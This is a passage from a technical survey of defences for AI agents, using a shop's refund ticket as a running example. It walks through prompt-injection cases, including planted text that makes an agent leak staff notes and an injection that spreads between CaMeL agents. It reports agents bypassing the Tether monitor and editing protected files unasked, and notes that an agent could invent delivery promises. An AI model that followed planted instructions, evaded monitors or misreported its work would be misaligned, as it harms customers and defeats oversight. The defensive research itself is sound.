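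Tan and colleagues' safety tests were small. They wrote a coding agent in ETAS and used ten scenarios to test the part that chooses which files to read. Four scenarios finished normally and six stopped where they should. Of six further test programs, the compiler accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four with deliberate faults, such as a write placed before its approval. The scenarios used scripted model replies, so they don't show how well a live model would write ETAS code.

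The compiler can use information about a program to leave unneeded history, tool descriptions and data out of the prompt, which reduced input by 67.8% across 12 workflows. Other optimisations made 26 test workflows run 23.2% faster, not counting time spent waiting for a model.

### Ticket 812, checked both ways

The table compares the monitor, which checks each call as it runs, with a type checker that uses the shop's four functions above:

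| Fault in the program | Monitor alone | Type checker first |
|---|---|---|
| It misspells the name of the reply | The customer gets the refund but no reply | Nothing runs |
| A rarely used branch grants the agent a right | The monitor refuses the grant if the program reaches that branch | Nothing runs |
| It calculates a refund of 380 euros | The monitor refuses the refund | `smallAmount` returns nothing, and the program has to deal with that |
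| The mail server fails after the refund | The customer gets the refund but no reply | The same |
| It refunds the wrong one of the customer's own orders | The refund goes through | The same |

The type checker finds the first two faults earlier, so the model can correct them before the program has done anything. The monitor still has to enforce the limit of one refund per ticket and refuse calls that need a privilege an administrator has revoked since the check.

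The main drawback is that the model has to write code that compiles. Zhao and colleagues found that how often it does so depends heavily on the model and the task. On simulated customer service tasks for a shop, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the code from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 3.2% of the code from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model. On a set of telephone company tasks, it rejected 89% of Gemini's code. DeepSeek solved 76.0% of all 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This is a large loss of 14 percentage points, although Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par".

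Odersky and colleagues found no such loss on two groups of tasks from the same benchmark. All three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher when writing Scala than when making tool calls, and at most 7.93% of the programs needed another attempt. The two studies share five authors but used different models and set-ups, so the loss may come from the way LACUNA runs a conversation rather than from type checking itself. Compiling took less than a second, which is short compared with the time a model needs to write the code.

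### What has to be trusted

The shop's grammar fits on half a page, and one person can check its parser. A compiler for a full programming language is far larger, and a mistake in it could let a forbidden program through. The Scala feature that tracks permissions is still experimental. It also needs a restricted mode that stops code from launching outside programs or using reflection, which is a way of looking up code by name at run time. Zhao and colleagues advise treating the model's code like any other untrusted code if that mode is not used.

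The libraries need just as much care. If the shop's library accidentally let programs create an `OwnOrder` from any number, the type checker would accept a refund on a stranger's order. In the system built by Odersky and colleagues, a programmer can mark a library module as safe, and the compiler exempts it from the restrictions. If the library lets agents start outside programs, the types don't cover what those programs do.

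The compiler also cannot verify that the shop listed each tool's effects correctly when it sorted the tools into classes. If the declaration of `issue_refund` left out the automatic email to the buyer, the type checker would accept the tool in a program that is not allowed to send messages.

Even when all of this is correct, planted text can lead the model to misuse the operations its task needs. In 1,898 prompt injection tests of LACUNA, 8 attacks succeeded. A developer can reduce this risk by giving each piece of generated code only the functions it needs. For example, the code that picks out the kettle from the list of orders doesn't need `issueRefund`.

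Single statements are enough for the five tools of ticket 812. Type-checked programs are more useful when an agent has to sort, filter or combine a lot of data between calls. In the bibliography tests, the ordinary tool-calling agent needed about four times as many model calls and 65 times as much input text as ELBA.

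## Rules that depend on earlier statements and on where data came from

Suppose the shop lets its agent read the notes that staff keep on customers, because they help it judge refund claims, and also lets it write its own replies. The planted line in ticket 812 now asks the agent to quote the notes:

```
READ NOTES ON AUTHOR
REPLY TO AUTHOR WITH "Our notes: third broken kettle since May, possible fraud"
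```

The agent has permission to read the notes and reply to the ticket's author, so the monitor allows both statements, and the customer learns what staff think of them. Checking statement classes or effect types doesn't prevent this, because every ordinary run also contains a read and a disclosure. To stop the leak, the monitor has to detect that the text of the reply came from the notes.

As with a second refund of 38 euros, the decision depends on *H*, the monitor's record of earlier statements.

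### Labels on data

A label is a record that the monitor keeps with each piece of data. In *Agenra*, the policy language mentioned at the start as coming close to the proposal, a label has three parts: a sensitivity level *s*, a set of categories *C* and a mark *t* that shows whether the source is trusted. When an operation combines two values, the result gets this label:

> (*s*₁, *C*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *C*₂, *t*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂)

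The result is as sensitive as the most sensitive value that went into it, and it counts as trusted only if all of them do. On ticket 812, the labels might look like this:

| Value | Sensitivity | Categories | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the ticket | Public | None | No |
| Record of order 5519 | Internal | Purchases | Yes |
| Staff notes on customer 204 | Confidential | Staff opinions | Yes |
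| Reply based on ticket and order | Internal | Purchases | No |
| Reply based on all three | Confidential | Purchases, staff opinions | No |

If the shop bars replies from including data above Internal, the monitor allows the first reply and refuses the one that draws on the notes. The trust mark supports a different kind of rule, such as requiring a trusted source for any bank account the shop pays into. Under that rule, the monitor would refuse an account number copied from the ticket, even though the number isn't secret.

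Some operations must be able to lower the sensitivity, or the agent could never tell the customer anything from the notes. The shop could write a program that returns only the date of the last contact and mark its output as Internal. The monitor then relies on that program to leave out everything else, because changing a label doesn't remove anything from the text.

A choice between two harmless messages can also leak a secret. Suppose the agent sends the stock reply `REFUSED` if the notes mention fraud, and `PHOTO_NEEDED` if they don't. Neither message contains any of the notes, but a customer who knows the pattern can tell whether the notes mention fraud. A label system can catch this by adding a condition's label to every step that depends on that condition.

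Labels are much harder to track through a language model, since any word it writes may depend on anything in its prompt. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present Fides, which tracks both secrecy and trust. As Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA*, Fides combines the labels of everything in the model's context into a single label and checks each tool call against it. Once the agent had read the staff notes, this check would block every later reply, including "your refund is on its way". To avoid this, Fides can hide selected information from the model. Microsoft announced in May 2026, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, that it had added Fides to its framework for building agents.

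### Rules about order

Developers often want their agents to do things in a certain order. For *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected public GitHub repositories containing a `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENT.md` file, which holds a developer's standing instructions for a coding agent. The repositories were for AI-agent projects created or actively maintained in 2026, excluding stubs, inactive projects and ones with faked popularity ratings. In 90% of the repositories, the file had rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests. Over 40% had nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official service.

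The paper doesn't give the number of repositories, and the sample covers only AI-agent projects, so the 90% may not hold for other kinds of work.

FAVA's own system uses a language model to turn such instructions into structured permissions, then a solver for logical formulas allows or blocks each action. It made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases, but mostly by blocking. On the two largest sets, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless actions. A program that blocked everything would have scored the same on one of those sets and slightly better on the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to how the model interpreted the instructions, not to the solver.

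A monitor can enforce a rule about order by remembering a little about what has already happened. Fred Schneider described such monitors as security automata in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). A security automaton has a set of states. For each state, it lists the actions that may come next and the state that each one leads to. If the next action isn't on the list, the monitor stops the program. The shop's limit of one refund per ticket needs only two states:

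| State | The agent tries a refund | The agent reads or replies |
|---|---|---|
| No refund yet | Allow, and move to "refunded" | Allow, and stay |
| Refunded | Block | Allow, and stay |

Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite moment, so that the monitor can step in just before it. It can't enforce "every ticket eventually gets an answer", because however long the customer has waited, the agent might still answer. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. A monitor can prevent the agent from finishing, but it can't make the agent resolve or escalate anything. Secrecy is also difficult to enforce, because whether a reply reveals the staff notes depends on what the agent would have written if the notes had been different, and the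 monitor observes only one run. Labelling avoids this problem by treating every reply that the notes could have influenced as if it revealed them, so it also blocks some replies that reveal nothing.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, a system with a small language for rules about the sequence of an agent's calls. A `Before` rule can require that the agent look up a customer's identity before it opens an order, that the lookup succeed, and that the customer own that order. Agent-C can also check facts that aren't in the history of calls, such as whether a refund would go to the original payment method. An `After` rule can require the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C can't force the agent to close a file, but it reports an error if the agent stops with one still open.

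On simulated customer service tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules from 77.4% to 100%. The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C blocks any call that would break a rule. The small increase in completed tasks, from 71.8% to 75.2%, is more informative.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models so that the one with access to tools never reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Much of the later work on agents and untrusted data builds on CaMeL.

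In CaMeL, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Nikolaou and colleagues give a short example of such a program:

```python
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
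```

The function `query_ai_assistant` calls the quarantined model. An attacker who posts instructions in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before the messages were fetched and never sees them. But the attacker might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that can refuse the call based on those records. For example, a policy could refuse to send anything to an address taken from a public channel.

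Like Progent, CaMeL relies on a trustworthy request from the user. For ticket 812, the shop would therefore have to give the privileged model its own instruction, such as "handle this ticket by the refund procedure", and pass the customer's text only to the quarantined model, which could fill in a few fields such as the order number and the type of complaint. The privileged model would write much the same program for every ticket, so the shop might as well write it by hand.

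*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent calls another. The researchers asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the records and the second summarised them, and neither changed its program. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, the third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that sent the email.

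Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, 0.0% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL and 12.9% with no protection. The benchmark's attacks did exploit the flaw, but rarely. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

CaMeLoT checks the privileged model's program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and tests it against rules such as "on every path, the agent confirms the alert before it disconnects the computer". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the model, which can then repair the program. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject safe programs. While the program runs, CaMeL still has to check anything that depends on actual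 values.

Zhou and Zhang describe several other successors. LLMbda has machine-checked proofs about how far protected data can influence what an observer sees. APPA is meant to let an agent continue by another route after a rule blocks it.

### SPA: a plan with visible dependencies

SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, also plans before reading, but its plans use a much smaller language than Python. Its planner writes one complete plan for each request, as a list of steps in JSON:

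| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| `retrieve` | Loads a result saved from an earlier request |
| `tool` | Calls a tool; no other step can affect an outside system |
| `q-llm` | Has a quarantined model turn text into structured data |
| `display` | Shows something to the user |
| `condition` | Runs one of two lists of steps |
| `loop` | Repeats a list of steps for each item in a collection |

The grammar is strict about what may stand as an argument in a step. An argument may be a variable, part of a variable, a fixed value, or a list or object made from these. It can't contain arithmetic, text templates or functions that the plan defines itself. In simplified notation:

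| Argument | Does SPA's grammar allow it? |
|---|---|
| `order.price` | Yes |
| `[order.item, 38]` | Yes |
| `order.price / 2` | No, because it is arithmetic |
| `"Refund for {order.item}"` | No, because it is a template |
| `choose_amount(order, ticket)` | No, because it calls a function the plan defines |

These limits let a checker find everything a step depends on by listing the variables in its arguments. If the grammar allowed `choose_amount`, the checker would have to analyse the function's code, which is the problem SQL has with `close_account`. A plan that needs half the price has to get it from a tool, and the result carries a label like any other. Conditions may use only eight fixed tests, such as "equal" and "less than", and a plan has to express "and" by putting one condition inside another.

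SPA works out a label for each step before anything runs:

> label(step) = label(conditions around the step) ⊔ label(*x*₁) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(*xₙ*)

Here *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the variables in the step's arguments. Each tool has a maximum confidentiality level and a minimum trust level for its input. If any tool call fails either test, SPA rejects the whole plan. It doesn't let the planner try again, because the planner might keep changing an unsafe plan until it passed.

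This can block a lot of legitimate work, as ticket 812 shows. Suppose the plan issues a refund if the quarantined model finds that the kettle arrived broken. The price is trusted because it comes from the shop's records, but the condition depends on the customer's complaint, which is untrusted. If the refund tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects this plan and every other refund that depends on a customer's complaint. The shop could drop the requirement, but SPA sets one trust level for the whole tool, so the tool would then also accept an order number copied from the ticket. Girrens and Wang suggest a separate requirement for each argument as future work. Another option is a narrow exception, such as letting a customer's complaint trigger a refund of up to 50 euros on that customer's own order.

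They tested SPA with the small model GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 949 attack runs, and on a version that splits each task into several requests:

| Test | SPA's set-up | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Planning first, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | Planning first, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
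| Several requests | Planning first, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | Planning first, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Few attacks succeeded even without the label checks, so the checks could prevent only a few more, and they reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. On single requests, SPA rejected about 53% of the plans because they broke a label rule.

The tests with several requests were meant to cover attacks through saved data. Suppose an agent saves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA shows Tuesday's planner only a description of the invoice, so text planted in it can't influence the plan. SPA also saves the invoice's label, so an account number from the invoice would still be untrusted on Tuesday. Girrens and Wang point out that the benchmark's attacks only weakly test this delay,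 so the low rates in the lower half of the table aren't strong evidence about delayed attacks.

### Agenra: quotas, bound values and origins

Agenra combines labels with allowances that agents use up. In its main example, an agent must take the public fields from a private report, look up Alice's address in a directory, and send her the result only once. Text that the agent reads during the task may contain instructions to send the whole report, use a different address, or send the message again.

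The developer first declares what each tool does. For example, the `Send` tool has the effect `message.send(recipient)`, so the monitor checks the actual address in each call. A message to two recipients counts as two effects, even if both addresses are the same.

Two lists must each permit every effect, one from the user and one that the application sets as an upper limit. Each list has its own counters, so if the user permits two messages and the application permits one, the monitor refuses the second message.

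Each permission also has a quota, which is one unless the developer changes it. The monitor deducts from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails. This is sensible for refunds, because a payment may have gone through even if the confirmation never arrived. With a quota of one for `issue_refund`, the shop's monitor would block the second refund of 38 euros. If the payment system was down, staff would have to issue the refund.

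A shop with several agents would also need a shared counter. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they buy two. The system has to check and reserve the remaining quantity in a single step, so that two agents can't both reserve the last item. Agenra's proofs don't cover calls that run at the same time.

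**Values bound at run time.** The developer may not know Alice's address when writing the policy, so Agenra lets a permission refer to an empty slot, as in `message.send(@target)`, and the policy specifies which lookup may fill it. An address in an email or another tool's output can't fill the slot. If a later lookup returns a different address, the monitor disables the slot for the rest of the task. The shop could use this for a supplier's address. The mechanism wouldn't protect against a directory that returns the wrong address on the first lookup.

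**Origin rules.** A label shows how sensitive a text is, but not which tool produced it. An origin rule can require that the message body come from `Sanitize`, the tool that picks out the public fields. The agent refers to each stored result by an identifier, and the monitor looks up the value and its origin, so the agent can't send the private report by claiming it is the public version. Identical text from another tool also fails the rule.

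CaMeL's policy functions can enforce the same limits, but the developer has to write the counters and slots by hand. In a matched test, the CaMeL adapter needed 13 branches, compared with 3 for the Agenra adapter.

Like the type checker, Agenra relies on correct declarations of what each tool does.

### When a wider permission blocks legitimate work

Quotas make policies harder to change safely. Suppose an agent may delete objects A and B once each. The monitor searches its permissions in order and uses the first one that fits and still has quota left. Permission 1 covers one deletion of B, and permission 2 covers one deletion of A. Somebody then widens permission 1 so that it covers either object:

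| Agent's deletions | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A uses permission 2 and B uses permission 1 | A uses permission 1, and the monitor refuses B |
| B, then A | B uses permission 1 and A uses permission 2 | The same |
| A, then A | The monitor refuses the second deletion | The first uses permission 1 and the second uses permission 2 |

The change blocks a legitimate sequence, A then B, and allows a forbidden one, A twice, even though it only adds to what the agent may do. If these were refunds on two orders, the customer could be refunded twice for A and not at all for B. A test might easily miss this, because deleting either one alone still works, and so does deleting B and then A.

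Choosing more cleverly which permission to use doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of A or B, another allows a single deletion of A or C, and the agent starts by deleting A. The monitor will have to refuse B later if it uses the first permission, or C if it uses the second. It has to choose before the agent makes its next request, so any rule for choosing will block some legitimate sequence. Barth and Mitchell showed this in 2006 for licences to play digital music and video. A cleverer rule would also still let the agent delete A twice, once under each permission.

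Agenra can check a proposed change before anyone installs it. If *Adm*(*P*) is the set of call sequences that policy *P* admits, a new policy *P*′ preserves existing work when

> *Adm*(*P*) ⊆ *Adm*(*P*′)

Three kinds of change always pass: raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, and swapping two neighbouring permissions that could never apply to the same effect. For other changes, Agenra searches for a way to match the old and new counters so that whenever the old policy has enough quota left for a call, the new one does too. A program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, verifies the result.

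A certificate shows only that the change doesn't break existing work, so safety has to be checked separately. If somebody adds a second permission to delete A at the end of the list, every old sequence still runs, but the agent can now delete A twice.

The developers tested this on 51 policy changes that they wrote themselves. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the existing work and none of the 30 that broke some of it. Two of the certified changes still violated the separate safety rules. In a further test, Agenra certified a real change, in which Dyad, an AI tool for building apps, raised its free quota from five messages to ten. That result applies only to successful messages, because Dyad restores the quota when a message fails and Agenra's version doesn't.

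Checking a change took about a tenth of a second. To check safety, Agenra searches every possible sequence of events up to a chosen length. For the report task, searching up to six events, the shortest length at which the agent could deliver the report, took 0.8 seconds and 66,575 steps. Searching up to eight took 154 seconds and 12.3 million steps. A task that needs twenty calls would take far too long to check this way. When the developers raised the sending quota to two, the search found a sequence in which the agent sent the report twice.

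### Live trials and the rule that nobody wrote

The developers also ran live agents on the report task with no guard, with a guard they had written by hand for this one task, and with Agenra. Without attacks, the models Qwen and Hermes delivered the report in all five runs under each condition. The results under a fixed set of attacks were:

| Model | Guard | Runs in which the agent sent the private report | Runs in which it completed the task |
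|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Qwen | Hand-written | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Qwen | Agenra | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Hermes | None | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Hermes | Hand-written | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Hermes | Agenra | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The hand-written guard stopped these attacks as well as Agenra did, so the trials don't show that a special policy language is safer than careful ordinary code. The language's advantage is that a program can check changes to the policy. The guards didn't affect task completion, which fell just as far without them. In further tests with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those tests couldn't show any benefit.

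These trials used an early version of the policy, which required the message to be public but had no origin rule requiring its text to come from the report. An agent could therefore send Alice any public text, including text written by an attacker. No attack in the trials exploited this, but when the developers replayed recorded calls, the policy allowed five that the hand-written guard refused. Agenra's proofs were all still valid, because they show only that the monitor follows its policy.

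The developers then added the rule that the body must come from `Sanitize`. This rule blocked all five calls and still allowed all six legitimate orders of steps. But the agent could run `Sanitize` on an attacker's text instead of the report, and the result would satisfy the rule. This would also use up the only permission to release a report, so the agent could no longer send Alice the real one. A further rule about the input to `Sanitize` closed this gap.

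The shop could make the same mistake with its replies. A rule that replies may contain only public or internal information wouldn't stop the agent from promising a customer 500 euros, because the promise isn't secret. To prevent this, the shop could add an origin rule to its reply templates, so that only the result of `issue_refund` may fill in the amount.

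## Tasks that do not fit a closed language

Ticket 812 suits a closed language because the shop knew beforehand what the agent would need to do. If the shop dropped its refund procedure and told the agent to "sort out this complaint as you think best" for every ticket, the comparison with SQL would be much less helpful. Someone who types an UPDATE has already decided what should change, and the database checks only whether that person may change it. The shop's agent would also have to decide what should change.

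Customer 204 also mentions that the kettle was a birthday present for Saturday and is the second one to arrive broken. An experienced employee might consider the steps below. The middle column shows what the agent could write in the shop's language, if the shop allows free-text replies.

| Step | Statement available | What the monitor can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | `READ ORDERS OF AUTHOR` | Nothing important |
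| Look at the customer's photo of the kettle | None | |
| Find out whether other kettles from the same delivery broke | None | |
| Ask the courier what happened to the parcel | None | |
| Send a new kettle before Saturday | None | |
| Refund the 38 euros | `REFUND 38 ON #5519` | Whether the customer would prefer a kettle |
| Explain what went wrong | `REPLY TO AUTHOR WITH "..."` | Whether the explanation is true |
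| Pass the ticket to a colleague | `HAND OVER TO STAFF` | Whether the agent gave up too early |

The command language has no statement for half of these steps. Since the agent can't send a replacement kettle, it may well refund the old one instead, and the log will show an ordinary, authorised refund.

### Actions that nobody listed

The shop could add a statement for replacements, as it added classes for spending and disclosing, but only after somebody has thought of it, and the next complaint may need something else. Zhou and Zhang describe this as a general problem with delegating work to agents. The plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, because the agent may learn that it needs another document or a different tool only after seeing some results.

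*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require the agent to do some planning along the way. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an older benchmark, require this. A typical AgentDojo request is to pay a bill stored in a named file, and the agent can foresee that it will need one call to read the file and another to send the money. AgentDyn's tasks are also longer, at 7.1 steps on average against 3.5. Each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the shopper to log in first, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring every instruction the agent reads.

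Systems that commit to a plan or a list of tools at the start, including CaMeL, completed far fewer tasks. So did Progent, even though it can update its rules. Li and colleagues attribute this to accurate rules being harder to write for a larger set of tools (33 on average, against 20 in AgentDojo).

These results are evidence against fixing the plan early, which a closed language doesn't require. The shop's agent chooses each statement after reading the result of the last one. It could log in when a page required it, as long as the language had a statement for logging in. These benchmarks don't measure the separate problem of missing statements, because their designers supply the tools the tasks need.

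### Permitted replies that are false

The permission check allows the agent to reply "Your new kettle will arrive on Friday" even if nobody has sent a kettle. Secrecy labels don't block an invented delivery date, or a promise of 500 euros, because neither is secret. An origin rule can ensure that a refund amount in a template is real, but it can't verify an explanation the agent writes in its own words.

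Sometimes the model can select text instead of writing it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and may legally use only what the leaflet says. In the paper's design, the model finds the relevant passages and the software displays them unchanged, so every word comes from the leaflet. A manipulative user might still get the model to leave out a warning. The shop could quote its returns policy this way, but the policy doesn't explain why two kettles broke.

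### Valid statements that miss the user's meaning

Checking permissions by statement type doesn't show which of several permitted actions the user wanted. For example, `REFUND 38 ON #5519` is valid and authorised, but it may be the wrong response to a customer who needs a present by Saturday.

Attackers can also do harm using the same types of action that a legitimate task requires. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a system that limits an agent's types of action, scope and budget, with the model under the attacker's control. The limits stopped all the observed attempts to send data out. They reduced the success rate of attacks that destroyed data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that manipulated it from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 remaining cases analysed, 14 (78%) used the same type of action as the legitimate task. In two of those 14, the attacker changed a scheduled payment during a task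 that also required a write.

A narrower privilege, such as one that covers a single payment to a single payee, would help there. It can't help when the instruction is "as you think best", because the user hasn't specified anything narrower for the designer to write down.

### Tools that are languages themselves

The shop could fill every gap in the command vocabulary at once by giving the agent a shell or a browser. The monitor would then detect only that the agent ran a command or clicked a button.

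*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two software projects in which the user asks the agent to remove old build files and compile the program again. In both, the agent proposes `make clean && make`. This deletes the folder of build files in one project but the source code and the project's history in the other, because the projects define "clean" differently in a file called the Makefile.

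A checker could also read the Makefile and any scripts it calls, but no checker can get the answer right for every program. Rice's theorem, proved in 1951, states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. A property such as "deletes an order" is non-trivial because some programs have it and others don't.

The reason is easiest to see from a program with two lines:

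```
run_calculation()
delete_orders()
```

No checker can always tell whether a program will delete an order. A program can run any calculation that deletes nothing in its first line, then delete an order in its second. It reaches the second line only if the calculation finishes, so a checker that could always predict the deletion could also tell whether any such calculation finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every calculation. The same argument applies to sending a message or granting a right, with that action in the second line.

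The theorem means that a checker for a general language must sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all, although many particular programs are easy to classify. A checker can always detect whether a script contains the letters `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but that doesn't show whether the script deletes anything. The shop's own language avoids the problem because each statement makes one known call and then stops.

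### What a cautious estimate costs

A checker can choose to err in one direction only, as an effect type does by giving an upper limit on what a program may do. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes how to do this for scripts supplied to agents. If *E*(*p*) is the set of effects that script *p* can really have, the analyser computes a larger set *Ê*(*p*) and compares it with the set *C* of permitted effects:

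> *E*(*p*) ⊆ *Ê*(*p*) ⊆ *C*

The analyser works with summaries instead of actual values. A number becomes a range, for example, and a web address becomes a pattern.

Cautious summaries of what a shell script might do quickly become too broad to be useful. If a script deletes whatever folder the user names, the summary has to include every folder on the computer. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues point out in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* that almost any script is dangerous in some environment, so a tool that warned of every possible danger would flag nearly every script.

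Their main example is a 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, a computer game store. The script worked out the name of its own folder, stored it in a variable and later ran this line to empty the folder:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

If somebody started the script from inside that folder without typing a path, the variable stayed empty, and the line deleted every file the user had permission to delete. The usual program for checking shell scripts now warns about this line, but it gives the same warning for a corrected version that first tests whether the variable is empty.

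SaSh, a system built by Lazarek and colleagues, mostly assumes that commands succeed. It considers failure only where the script itself branches on it, and reports a danger only if it arises even under these favorable conditions. It found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 scripts, compared with 42 for the usual checker, and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. SaSh is very good at finding accidental bugs, but a permission check can't make the same assumptions, because an attacker would look for the unusual conditions that SaSh ignores.

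### Running the command before judging it

Running a program with a time limit does show what it does on that occasion. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built a monitor on this idea. For each shell command that the agent proposes, Tether takes five steps:

1. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the real file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a scratch folder.
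2. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. A local program holds each outgoing network request.
3. It translates this record into abstract actions. There are eleven, including read, copy, delete and upload.
4. It checks each action against a policy, using labels that follow the data from file to file.
5. If the policy allows all the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

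The eleven actions form a closed vocabulary like the shop's, but the agent still writes ordinary commands. Tether derives the actions from what each command did.

In the paper's main example, an agent may read `servers.csv`, a sensitive list of a company's equipment, but must not send it outside. The agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites the report with the list, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because overwriting the report gave it the list's label. A check on the command's text would have to treat both uploads the same way.

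Tether can't undo a network request it has already forwarded, even if the same command then does something forbidden.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of agents doing software and system administration work. Some of these agents were also pursuing a harmful side task. The comparison is with Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a second language model reviews commands:

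| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its own rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Most of Tether's false alarms were arguably correct. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in 7 it had contacted a host that the task didn't mention. In the other 17, the agent had read secret files, often by accident. A search through every file on the computer opens the secret ones too. System calls don't show whether the agent used their contents, so Tether treats them as used.

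The 100% covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. In 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other, recognising harm would require understanding the content, for instance when an agent puts malicious code in a file it may edit. Tether also can't follow what happens inside databases or background processes. A stricter policy can block databases and background processes, but many software tasks need them. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so the policy may raise more false alarms on new tasks.

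They also told an agent to try to get past the monitor. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after they had fixed gaps such as missing support for hard links, which give one file several names. Developers can permanently fix a bypass that has a specific cause like this, but that is harder when a language model decides what to allow.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, also runs each command in a sandbox first, but a language model then reads a short report of the effects and compares them with the user's request. This lets it block a deletion unless the user asked for it. Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked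 only 1.0% of the harmless tasks. The sandbox has no network connection by default, so an attempt to send data out appears in the report but no data leaves.

### A judge that reads plain-language rules

Neither sandbox can check whether a reply to a customer is true, but a language model can try to. In November 2026, Google released a preview of semantic governance policies, which use a model to judge each tool call. According to Google Cloud's *semantic governance overview*, administrators write the rules in ordinary English, and the software doesn't translate them into a policy language. A gateway outside the agent intercepts each proposed call. The judge receives the call, the rules and the conversation so far, and it passes the call only if the call both follows the rules and matches what the user asked for.

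*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. One rule lets the agent send unreleased quarterly results only to addresses inside the company. The judge allows an email to the financial controller and blocks one to an outside investor. Hidden text in a planning document also instructs the agent to delete some drafts, and the judge blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it. A closed grammar could restrict the addresses, but it couldn't recognise unreleased results in the body of an email.

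This flexibility loses most of what the earlier designs provided. The same call may get different verdicts on different days, and Google recommends a trial period in which the judge records its verdicts without enforcing them. A program also cannot prove that a new version of the rules is stricter than the old one, whereas AWS's analysis can do this for Cedar. The model can also misapply the rules. In Auto Mode, it sometimes allowed requests to hosts that were not on Tether's list of permitted hosts, even though it had the list.

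Planted text that fools the agent can also fool the judge, because both read the same conversation. Bhattarai and Vu argue that any model, including one acting as a guard, can sometimes be fooled if it has to separate instructions from data by content alone. Mediation in the preview is also incomplete, because the judge doesn't check responses that the model streams piece by piece.

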